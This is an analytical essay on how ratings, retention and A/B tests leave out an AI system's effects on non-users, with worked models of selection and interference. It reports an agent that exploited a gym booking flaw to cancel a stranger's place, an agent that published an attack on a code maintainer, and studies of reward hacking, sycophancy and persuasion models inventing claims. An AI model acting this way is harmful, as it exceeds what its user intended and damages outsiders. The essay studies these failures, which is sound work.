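# Harms to third parties and society that user-side AI metrics omit

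## What user-side metrics measure and whom they leave out

Companies that build AI systems judge them largely by user-side metrics, which measure what users report and do. These include ratings, satisfaction surveys, whether users return the following week, and comparisons of how users respond to different versions of a product. An AI system also affects people who never use it, such as someone who receives an email it wrote, the victim of a fraud it helped to prepare, or a worker whose job it takes over. These effects show up in user-side metrics only if they change what some user reports or does, which they may not.

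The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts, usually its user or the business that deploys it. A third party, or outsider, is anyone else the system's action affects. These roles depend on the interaction, so a woman who uses a chatbot every day is still an outsider when somebody else's system emails her. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it, and factory smoke is the standard example.

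An Australian gym booking that made the news in August 2026 has all of these parts on a small scale. A Melbourne man, whom ABC News called Andrew when it broke the story on 10 August, had an AI agent book his gym classes. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages, booking or buying, as well as answer questions. Andrew's was OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) gives the sequence. The agent first found that the booking software would let it reserve places weeks or months (accounts differ) before the gym opened them to members. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, to test whether the software would allow it, and told Andrew, "you've moved from #4 to #3 already".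 When Andrew asked it to undo the cancellation, it said it could not add the other person back.

Nearly everything known about this incident comes from Andrew. He works for a company that sells AI products, and *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, from the Australian Computer Society (ACS), quotes a popular online comment that doubted him for that reason. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, which reprints a BBC report, dates the incident to April and adds that he has since deleted his blog post about it and declined an interview. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told ACS that the newest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to do such things. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents behave this way, but it is a useful example because the user's gain and the stranger's loss are both easy to see.

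### What each metric would have recorded

One user-side metric is task success. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it is interested in "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". A check of that kind would look at Andrew's place in the queue. He wanted first place and got third, so a strict check would score a failure and a lenient one would score some progress. The early bookings would pass either check. Neither check counts the harm to the member who lost a place. If the agent had gone on to remove the people in second and third place as well, the strict check would have scored a success.

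A rating was the metric most likely to register a problem, because Andrew objected. If asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at that moment, he might well have pressed thumbs-down, but a developer could not have distinguished his click from that of a user annoyed at still being third. He also might not have pressed it, since he wrote on his blog, as SigmaLive quotes him, "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful." His objection covered only part of what the agent had done to other people. The early bookings took places before other members could compete for them, and in TechSpot's sequence of events, Andrew responded to that news by asking about the waitlist too. He knew about the cancellation only because the agent told him.

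Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to things they find useful. Andrew returned straight away, and ACS reports that he used the same agent to write to the software provider about the security flaw. A usage log would show the request to undo the cancellation and the later work on the report as more activity by an engaged user.

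An A/B test gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the groups. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's small-scale A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that retention is probably the main quantity in most such tests of chatbots, though that is a guess about company practice. Suppose that one version of a class-booking agent tampers with other people's reservations and the other doesn't. The first version would get its users into more classes, so it would score higher on task success and quite possibly on retention. The people who lost their places would not appear in either group's figures unless they also used the product, so a choice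 based on those figures would give no weight to the harm to non-users.

Developers do have other checks. The launch process OpenAI described in May 2025 included safety evaluations that could block a release, but these dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user", whose victims are very often third parties. A test built around malicious users could easily miss a case like Andrew's, where the errand was innocent and the harm came from the method the agent chose.

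The same document says that some expert testers felt an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was slightly off, while users who tried it in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update. Within days it withdrew the update, which had been flattering people, validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI said the launch was the wrong call and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. That promise gives user signals less weight, but the concerns OpenAI named were mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, which are mainly dangers to the user. It did not separately mention the people users were angry at.

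### Direct and social alignment

"Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue, without specifying which people. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds. A system has direct alignment when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals take into account the welfare of everybody it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, but concede that these can be separate parties. They were separate at the gym, where Anthropic supplied the model and Andrew ran the agent.

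They explain the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and colleges, and makes biased hiring decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program produces the bias Ted was trying to avoid. Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment because the recommender meets Mark's goal but harms society.

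Later in the paper, Korinek and Balwit return to the example of Mark and change only his reaction. His recommender polarises the public as much as before, but now he is dismayed to discover it. They use this version to illustrate a failure of direct alignment, in which Mark gave the system too narrow a goal.

In Andrew's case too, the agent failed the user as well as the stranger, because Andrew did not want a stranger thrown off the list. Australia's signals and cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), classed the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intention. By that definition, the fault lies in the conflict with what Andrew intended. If the user had been happy with the result, there would have been no conflict, but the person at the front of the queue would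 have been no better off.

User-side metrics measure direct alignment at best. Korinek and Balwit observe that, under direct alignment, effects on other people count only to the extent that the operator is altruistic. Similarly, a user's rating reflects harm to an outsider only as far as the user knows about it and minds. Sometimes users do, but the effect on the metric is faint and depends on the user's conscience rather than the size of the harm, so the metric measures such harm poorly.

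An AI system can be socially aligned even if some people lose from it. When one company improves its AI system and takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers a large loss, but Korinek and Balwit still count the system as aligned with society at large, because society has decided to allow lawful competition that benefits consumers. Losses that reach people only through prices or wages, such as the fall in pay when AI displaces workers, are called pecuniary externalities. Korinek and Balwit want society to weigh these losses against the gains, and they say a system that displaces some jobs may be well worth having. They also accept that no society agrees on how to rank every outcome, so by their practical standard, a system violates social alignment when its choices contradict rankings on which people broadly agree.

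Using a security hole to remove a stranger from a waitlist presumably fails that standard almost anywhere. If an agent breaks no rule but presses the booking button faster than any human can, someone still loses a place, and people may not agree on whether that is acceptable.

### How the effects reach outsiders

The omitted effects travel by four routes, and they differ in what the user could have noticed.

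At the gym, the agent acted directly on a stranger. The user may never hear of it, and the stranger may never learn whose agent it was. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a first-hand account by a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After the maintainer rejected a code change submitted by an agent, the agent wrote and published an attack on the maintainer's character. When the account first appeared, the maintainer did not know who owned the agent, so could not complain to the owner. Agent spam, OpenAI's name for unwanted posting by agents on other people's sites, also affects strangers directly.

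Sometimes users do harm with the system's help. For example, a user might ask for a convincing message and use it to cheat a buyer. This user knows about the harm and is pleased with the result, so a high rating is, if anything, a sign that the deception worked. Asking users to rate more carefully would not help.

Advice can harm outsiders less visibly, since the system does not act on them directly and the user usually means no harm. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tests for this in medicine, where the user is often a caregiver and the patient may be an infant or an animal that cannot rate the advice. Its benchmark has 450 cases from eldercare, paediatrics and veterinary care, and varies the caregiver's stated preference while keeping the facts about the patient fixed. When the caregiver leaned towards the clinically worse option, models switched to inappropriate care substantially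 more often than they did over a neutral conversation. In matched cases, it made little difference overall whether the preference came from the patient or the caregiver, even though a caregiver's preference puts the consequences on someone else. Because the cases are constructed, they show a tendency in the models but not how many real patients it has harmed.

Outside medicine, the clearest example is conversations about relationships, which nearly always concern someone who is absent. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2026 finding that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. An automatic classifier judged this by criteria such as Claude's willingness to push back. It did not measure what users then did to their partners or relatives.

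The last route is accumulation, in which many uses that are each harmless or nearly so add up to a change in a market or in something that people share. Mark's recommender is an example, since no single recommendation polarises a country. In another example, The Shamblog reports that Matplotlib was already struggling before the attack with a surge of low-quality contributions that coding agents had made easy to produce, and that reviewing them strained the volunteers. Each contributor may have been happy with the tool, but their ratings would not show that the reviewers' time was running short.

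Real cases can mix the routes. Andrew did not intend to cancel anyone's place, but he did ask to go to the top of a queue, which necessarily moves someone else down. Some of the harm therefore came from his request, before the agent found any flaw.

### Benefits are missing too

User-side metrics also leave out the good that AI systems do for people who are not using them. Korinek and Balwit give the example of a tool for scientific discovery whose benefits to society far exceed what its developer earns from it. In the gym episode, the people in second and third place each made an unearned gain of one place when the agent removed the person ahead of them. More usefully, the software provider received a warning about a flaw that had let anyone cancel anyone else's booking, and if it acted on the warning, every member of the gym is a little safer. Andrew's rating would not reflect any of these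 benefits, so the omission alone does not show that AI systems do outsiders more harm than good. The balance may well differ from one route to the next, and measuring it requires evidence about the outsiders themselves.

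## Why choosing the version users like best does not protect outsiders

A developer who releases the version that users like best may be helping everyone else, hurting them or doing neither. A small model shows what the result depends on. Let U be the benefit a version brings to its users, and let E be its effect on everyone else, which is negative when outsiders lose. Total welfare W is then

W = U + E

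The developer has several candidate versions, can measure U for each one, knows nothing about E, and releases the version with the highest U.

How choosing the version users like best affects outsiders depends on the correlation between U and E across the candidates, usually written ρ. When ρ is positive, versions that are better for users tend to be better for outsiders too. When it is negative, they tend to be worse for outsiders, and when it is zero, the users' ranking gives no information about outsiders. Because ρ describes differences between versions, it does not show whether a particular system that satisfies its user also behaves well toward outsiders.

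### Ten candidates

Suppose there are ten candidates, and U and E follow a joint normal distribution, which is the bell curve extended to two quantities. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean. In a joint normal distribution, a version x standard deviations above average on U is on average ρx standard deviations above average on E. The released version's expected E is therefore 1.54ρ standard deviations from the mean.

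At ρ = 0, the released version's expected score for outsiders, relative to the average candidate, is zero, the same as if the developer had chosen at random. At ρ = −0.5 it is −0.77, and the released version is worse for outsiders than the average candidate about four times in five. At ρ = +0.5 it is +0.77, even though the developer did not consider outsiders.

The mean here is the average candidate, which may be harmful. If all ten versions send strangers unwanted email, choosing at ρ = 0 produces a typical amount of it, so selection neither adds to the harm nor reduces it.

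Total welfare can also rise while outsiders lose. If the effects on users (U) and outsiders (E) vary by the same amount across versions, then at a correlation of ρ = −0.5 users gain 1.54 and outsiders lose 0.77, so the total rises by 0.77. At that correlation, selection lowers total welfare only if the effects on outsiders vary more than twice as much as the effects on users. That is plausible for an agent whose shortcuts save its user a few minutes but can seriously harm a stranger, and less plausible for a spelling corrector.

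Ten is a realistic number of candidates. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors vote between two anonymous answers. They found that between January and March 2025 Meta privately tested 27 variants there and Google tested ten. They describe choosing among several final candidates as very common and say that a clear lead on such a leaderboard can tip the choice, though their count does not measure how much weight either company gave to the votes. The winner's expected lead on U is about 2.0 standard deviations with 27 candidates and 0.56 with two, as in a simple A/B test. At ρ = −0.5, the outsiders' expected loss is 0.28 with two candidates, 0.77 with ten and 1.0 with 27.

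Real measurements of U are noisy, which weakens the effect. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. The more this noise determines which version wins, the less the selection helps or harms outsiders, and the less it benefits users.

### When users gain at other people's expense

User satisfaction and outsiders' welfare are negatively correlated when harming somebody else is the easiest way to get what the user wants. Queues, like the waitlist at the Melbourne gym, are the clearest example. Persuasion is another, because a seller's AI system can win a sale by improving the pitch or by inventing a feature, and inventing one is often easier.

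In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, chose between pairs of messages, and the training reinforced whichever message the majority preferred. The models wrote on behalf of the seller, the candidate or the person posting, so the audience members were outsiders. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone.

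Harm became more common after training in nine of the ten pairings of a model with a type of harm. For example, the share of one model's posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. But the other model's share fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%, while its posts also became more popular. Disinformation therefore moved in opposite directions in two models trained on the same task, which suggests that ρ has to be measured and can't be inferred from the task alone. The audience was artificial, but in 925 comparisons by real people, 56.2% favoured a trained model's product descriptions over the untrained model's, so the gain in sales appeal was probably real.

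The correlation ρ is near zero when the harm is a by-product that neither helps nor hinders the user. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for everyone else. The agent's user gets the prices they want and would presumably be just as happy with a version that sent fewer queries, so ratings would favour neither version. If constant querying produced fresher prices and users liked that, ρ would turn negative.

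A positive correlation can arise because users care about the people affected, or because they will meet them again. Someone who lets an assistant write to a colleague will hear about it if the message was rude or wrong, and will probably rate the assistant lower. Competence also raises ρ, since a version that misreads fewer documents makes fewer mistakes that harm its user and fewer that harm other people.

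A developer often releases one version for all of these tasks. The overall correlation may then be positive because most tasks are like the email to a colleague, even though the same choice makes outsiders worse off in queues and sales.

### From choosing to optimising

Picking one of ten finished versions is a fairly weak form of optimisation. Training on user feedback repeatedly adjusts a system towards whatever raises its score, and can produce behaviour that would not appear in a sample of ten. A correlation that held among the ten may not hold for that behaviour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a measure and a target in one set of cases does not establish that maximising the measure will maximise the target. It adds that stronger optimisation does not always make things worse, and that the outcome depends on the measure,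 the available choices and the setting.

The ten-candidate example understates this danger because it uses a bell curve. Since U = W − E, harm to outsiders is exactly the error a developer makes by treating U as W. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) analyses proxies whose error has heavier tails than the true goal, so extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal. As the error's tails get heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers shrinks to zero and then turns negative, at which point further optimisation lowers the goal. An AI product could fit this description if most versions barely affected outsiders and a few pleased users by doing outsiders enormous harm.

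Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that the reversal is certain under some conditions. In their model, a human gives a robot a score that covers only some of the attributes of the world the human cares about. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on shared resources, so eventually more of one means less of another. The robot then raises the score as high as possible.

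Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. To represent people's limited attention, the model caps the sum of the squares of these values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer scores the system on revenue and engagement quality alone. The table shows one course the values could take under this cap. The starting values are invented to give round numbers, and no value can fall below zero.

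| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Score (first two) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the score raises total utility up to the middle row, so a designer who checked there would conclude that the score works. Past that row, every further gain in the score lowers total utility.

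If the process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value. If any content diversity were left, the robot could reduce it a little further, use the freed attention to raise revenue and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. Total utility also ends below any given level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough and that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or, usually because of diminishing returns, undesirable. The result holds whichever attributes the designer puts in the score.

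In this model, the attributes left out of the score are ones that matter to the human who set it. For example, a designer who cares about community well-being but can't measure it will regret the outcome. The theorem applies to outsiders only if "the human" means society as a whole, and then the actual developer and its users may be content with the outcome and have no reason to stop. The assumption of shared resources also needs checking case by case. It holds for places in a gym class and the hours of volunteer reviewers, but not for a clearer explanation of a maths problem, which takes nothing from anyone else.

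Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work under certain conditions. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, any gain in a suitable score is a real gain. But the robot would then have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. The human can instead keep updating the score to cover whatever currently matters most. This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough between updates and doesn't reduce the missing attributes without raising the score. With both remedies and some further assumptions about the shape of the utility function, the process reaches the best possible state.

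In the proof for the second remedy, the human sees the state of the whole world before choosing each new score. Developers also revise their systems regularly, but a developer who relies on user ratings to do so would not see that outsiders' interests had become the most urgent.

Later work shows that a small mistake in the score can cause large damage. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a stepping stone is worth a twentieth as much as the real goal in the score. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so staying on the stepping stone gives a higher average score, and an agent that maximises the score never moves on. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) finds that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its score contains an astronomical amount of information about what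 people want, whereas an agent of limited capability can do better than the status quo with a much cruder score.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not cover. Factories that pay by the piece similarly risk getting more pieces of lower quality.

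In their simplest case, a worker divides effort between one task that the employer can measure and another that the employer can't. If the measurement contains no error, the best rate of reward for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the worker's cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reward the measured task less than it is worth. When doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher. If care for outsiders is the unmeasured task, a positive C₁₂ corresponds roughly to a negative ρ.

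Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an essential task can't be measured and competes for a worker's attention with one that can, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, since the owner also wants courtesy and attention to detail and can't measure either. They assume people will do some work without a bonus. The AI counterpart would be to leave user ratings out of training for tasks where a lot is at stake for outsiders and nobody checks how they fare.

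Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the analysis to AI training. They assume that a system divides limited effort among many aspects of quality, and that the developer evaluates only some of them. An evaluated aspect gets the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unevaluated one gets only (1 − λ)w. Here w is how much the principal values the aspect, r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, rather than goals absorbed from the principal. At λ = 0.8, an unevaluated aspect gets only a fifth of the weight w. The loss is smaller when the aspect improves along with an evaluated one, which is again the case of a positive ρ.

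For outsiders, w is the important quantity because it represents the principal's values. Wang and Huang assume that w is always above zero, but if a principal does not care about strangers, w is zero for strangers' interests, and so the weight on those interests is also zero, whatever the value of λ.

Wang and Huang also argue that the gap widens as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need their own checks. If every pair interacts, ten tools require 55 checks (one for each tool and one for each of the 45 pairs), and 20 tools require 210. A developer that went from ten tools to 20 and doubled its checks from 30 to 60 would see coverage fall from 55% to 29%. These figures depend on each pair needing a separate check, but one rule, such as a ban on deleting other people's data, might cover many pairs.

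### Refusals, rules and laws

In practice, developers know something about E because they run safety tests, and they discard or repair versions that fail. The remaining candidates vary less in the harm they do, so a loss of 0.77 standard deviations is smaller in absolute terms. Fixed rules similarly limit the worst case in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, which requires that a neglected attribute can fall very low. A rule that the system can't break sets a minimum for that attribute. Under the theorem, neglected attributes still fall to their lowest possible value, which is now the lowest the rule permits. A ban on touching other people's reservations would have prevented the cancellation at the gym, but training for successful bookings would still favour an agent that takes every place the instant it opens.

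Holmstrom and Milgrom give a reason to prefer such bans when performance is hard to measure. An office can enforce a rule against personal phone calls more easily than a rule that limits them to 2% of working hours. But they also show that the best set of bans can exclude a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, because the first is more tempting to overdo. For example, a ban on contacting strangers prevents an agent from sending spam, but also from warning a company about a security flaw.

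Trained refusals give outsiders a weight that doesn't depend on the user's rating, which in Wang and Huang's terms means a low λ for the conduct the refusals cover. It is less clear how well this survives further training on user approval. El and Zou found that harmful content increased even when they told their models to stay truthful, though these were small models and today's leading systems may hold up better. Refusals also work best against requests that look bad. One of El and Zou's trained models wrote a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, and the request for that post gave no reason to refuse.

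The law can make a developer take E into account by charging for harm. Suppose it charges the developer for a share p of any harm to outsiders and, for simplicity, pays the developer the same share of any benefit. The developer then picks the version with the highest U + pE. With ten candidates, ρ = −0.5 and equal spreads, a share of 0.1 reduces the outsiders' expected loss only from 0.77 to 0.65. The loss reaches zero only at a share of 0.5. At a share of 1 the developer is maximising W itself, and outsiders can expect to be 0.77 better off than under the average candidate. A law that penalises only one harm in ten therefore changes little unless the penalty is several times the damage.

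Those responsible for a harm are likely to pay for only a small share of it when it is hard to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that placed a harmful order forty times before anyone looked. The seller's web page, the search that found it, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders and infrequent reviews all contributed, so it is hard to say who should pay. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, a company flooded with queries by a price-monitoring agent could see the traffic but could not identify the account behind it.

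Competition might also correct some of the problem without any law. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to raising a proxy score, such as by passing a test without solving the problem. When agents divert a lot, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work earns more, which draws some capacity back. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Each investor treats that risk as given, so none of them accounts for the harm to everyone else. With values that AI models suggested as plausible, Pinter's model produces fairly little diversion, but this is weak evidence about real firms.

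In Pinter's model, extra checking does not automatically solve this, even when every firm does it. Checking pushes agents back towards useful work, but wages then rise, useful AI work earns less, and some of the diversion returns. Welfare can rise if firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to checking. A firm that did this alone would bear the whole cost, while others would get most of the benefit from the lower common risk.

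## Why A/B tests cancel out effects on other people

The developer in the ten-candidate example knew nothing about E, the effect on outsiders. An A/B test usually can't fill even part of that gap. Its users also receive messages from other people's agents and compete with them for places, but comparing two groups of users cancels out whatever happens to both.

An ordinary A/B test assumes "no interference", meaning that each person's outcome depends only on the version that person received. This is close enough to true for a change such as a new font. The control group then shows what would have happened to the treated group without the change, so the difference between the groups is the effect of the change. When one person's treatment affects somebody else, statisticians call the effect interference, or a spillover.

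Harm to outsiders breaks the assumption in two ways. First, non-users, like the gym members in the booking example, are not in the sample. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) points out that the standard measures built to handle interference also cover only participants in the study. Second, if both groups of users receive the same spillover, it lowers both averages equally and cancels out when the developer subtracts one from the other.

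### A region with 200,000 people

Suppose 10,000 of a region's 200,000 residents use an AI assistant. The developer gives a random half of these users a new agent that each week sends 20 more unsolicited messages and saves its user five minutes. That makes 100,000 extra messages a week. If they reach residents at random, 95% go to non-users, and each resident receives an average of 0.5 a week, whichever group they are in. At 30 seconds per message, each resident loses an average of 15 seconds a week.

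| Group | People | Minutes saved per person | Minutes lost per person | Net for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the agent | 5,000 | 5 | 0.25 | +23,750 |
| Users without it | 5,000 | 0 | 0.25 | −1,250 |
| Non-users | 190,000 | 0 | 0.25 | −47,500 |
| Everyone | 200,000 | | | −25,000 |

The A/B test compares the first two rows. Treated users are 4.75 minutes better off and control users 0.25 minutes worse off, so the test shows a gain of five minutes per treated user. But across the region, the messages take up 50,000 minutes and the agent saves only 25,000. If the developer gives the agent to all 10,000 users, the messages take up 100,000 minutes a week and the agent saves 50,000, for a net loss of 50,000.

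Most of that loss, 95,000 of the 100,000 minutes, falls on non-users, and the test leaves them out. After the full release, each user loses half a minute a week to other users' agents, so the true gain per user is 4.5 minutes, and the test overstated it by only half a minute. A developer who corrected that error would still release the agent, because the corrected figure still excludes the losses to non-users.

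These numbers are invented, and whether the agent does net harm depends on the 30-second loss per recipient. Each message saves its sender 15 seconds, so the agent is harmful overall if the average recipient loses more than that, and beneficial if a good spam filter cuts the loss to five seconds. The test measures a five-minute gain in both cases, and would measure the same gain if the recipients welcomed the messages.

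Starting with a smaller test makes the harm harder to notice. With 100 treated users, each resident would lose about a third of a second a week to the extra messages, while each treated user would still gain five minutes.

### Putting the missing effect into numbers

In *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, Hu, Li and Wager (2021) separate two effects that an ordinary A/B test conflates. The average direct effect is how much a person's treatment changes that person's own outcome. The average indirect effect is the total change it causes in everyone else's outcomes. They prove that when an experimenter assigns each person independently at random, the two add up to the effect of slightly raising everyone's chance of treatment.

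In the example, the direct effect is +5 minutes. Among users only, the indirect effect is −0.5 minutes, because one message in 20 reaches another user, and the total is the 4.5 minutes found above. If the total also includes residents who can't receive the agent, the indirect effect is −10 minutes and the net gain becomes a net loss of 5 minutes per user.

*Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate measure of the effect on people outside the treatment. Its example is a ride-hailing app that highlights economy cars. Drivers of premium cars can't receive the highlighting, but they may lose passengers to economy cars or gain passengers who dislike being steered. The "secondary total treatment effect" is the difference in outcomes for those drivers between highlighting every economy car and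 highlighting none. In one of two field experiments, correcting for interference reversed the sign and statistical significance of the main metric used for the decision.

The method needs a record of who dealt with whom and how each person fared. A ride-hailing company has that record for its premium drivers, but the developer of an email agent has very little of it for a stranger whose address the agent found online.

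### Treating whole regions

Experimenters can recover the missing effect by randomising groups instead of individuals. In cluster randomisation, either everyone eligible in a cluster gets the new version or nobody does, and the experimenter compares clusters. The clusters can be cities, or sets of people or products that mostly affect one another.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured how much interference between listings biased an A/B test on Airbnb. The test raised the platform fee for some hosts. They sorted listings into clusters, then randomised individual listings in a quarter of the clusters and whole clusters in the rest. Randomising by individual listing gave an estimated loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. At least 19.76% of that estimate was due to interference, which leaves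 a loss of at most about 0.28. The likely reason is that some guests put off by the higher fee booked listings in the control group instead, which raised the control group's bookings and widened the gap.

Advertisers have had the same problem. *SERP Interference Network and Its Applications in Search Advertising* (2025) reports that a team's earlier tests, which split products into two groups, had largely overstated the benefit of changes because of spillovers. When the team instead randomised clusters of products that appear together on search pages, the result was consistent with the gain after launch.

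A regional test of the messaging agent would give it to every user in half of a set of similar regions and to nobody in the others. If messages stayed within their region, the average resident of a treated region would be 0.25 minutes a week worse off than the average resident of an untreated region. The developer would detect this loss only by measuring non-users too, for instance by surveying residents' welfare or tracking the share of recipients who complain. Comparing users alone would still show a gain of 4.5 minutes.

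Regional tests can't detect harm that crosses from treated regions to untreated ones. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) stresses that clusters need tight links inside them and few links between them. Email doesn't fit that description well. If a quarter of the treated regions' messages went to the untreated regions, residents of both would be equally worse off and the comparison would show no effect. If half did, treated regions would appear to gain 0.25 minutes per resident, or five minutes per user, which is the same result as the ordinary A/B test.

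### The French job-placement trial

In a two-stage design, the experimenter randomises the share of people to treat in each area, including zero in some, and then randomises which individuals to treat. The experimenter can then directly measure the treatment's effect on people who don't receive it by comparing untreated people in treated areas with people in areas where nobody was treated.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study a French programme in which private agencies intensively counselled unemployed graduates under 30. Critics suspected that such programmes helped some people get jobs that others would otherwise have had. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling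 (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly selected who would receive the offer.

The main analysis covers 11,806 people who did not report having a job at the start. After eight months, those offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than people in the same areas who had no offer. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference, and the programme would have looked successful. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas where nobody was offered counselling. Compared with job seekers in those areas, people offered counselling were only 0.3 points more likely to have long-term work, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

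This result resembles the messaging example. Competition for jobs affected both groups in a treated town, so it cancelled out when the two were compared. Only 43% of these job seekers took up the offer, and the rest faced stiffer competition without the benefit of counselling.

Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants, 36 found long-term work within eight months because of the programme. The same areas had about 2,300 untreated job seekers for every 1,000 participants, and an estimated 48 of them were displaced. Without the untouched areas for comparison, the researchers would have estimated 57 jobs gained and nobody displaced. They warn against reading much into the net loss of 12, since the data are also compatible with zero. By 12 months, participants' advantage in finding long-term work had disappeared.

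The evidence of displacement is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is significant only at the 10% level. It was 4.3 points for men and not distinguishable from zero for women, a difference that Crépon and colleagues did not expect and could not properly explain. Untreated people lost 7.7 points in the labour markets where jobs were scarcest, and there was no clear loss elsewhere. This pattern is more persuasive because their theory predicted it.

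Even in this trial, the researchers had no data on most of the people who may have been harmed. Eligible graduates were on average only 19% of young job seekers in their occupations, and the others may have lost jobs to them too. Raising the treated share of eligible graduates from 25% to 75% therefore changed the treated share of all young job seekers by less than ten points. The trial could not show whether displacement grew as more people received counselling. Any spillover into towns where no one received counselling would also have made the harm look smaller than it was.

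The two-stage design would show whether users without an AI agent are worse off when their neighbours get it. Extending the survey to non-users would cover the other 95% of the recipients.

### Switching a whole market on and off

In a switchback experiment, everyone in the market has the new version during randomly chosen periods and nobody has it during the others. The experimenter then compares the two kinds of period. There is no simultaneous control group for spillovers between people to contaminate. The developer still has to measure what happens to non-users in each period.

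The weakness of switching is carryover, meaning effects that last beyond the period that caused them. A message that an agent sends on Monday may take up somebody's time on Wednesday, after the developer has switched the agent off. The "off" period then looks worse than it should, and the harm looks smaller than it is. Holtz and colleagues note that switching also gives users an inconsistent experience and works poorly at Airbnb, where guests may return over days or weeks before they book. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) advises caution when switching is expensive or when users and regions interact in complicated ways.

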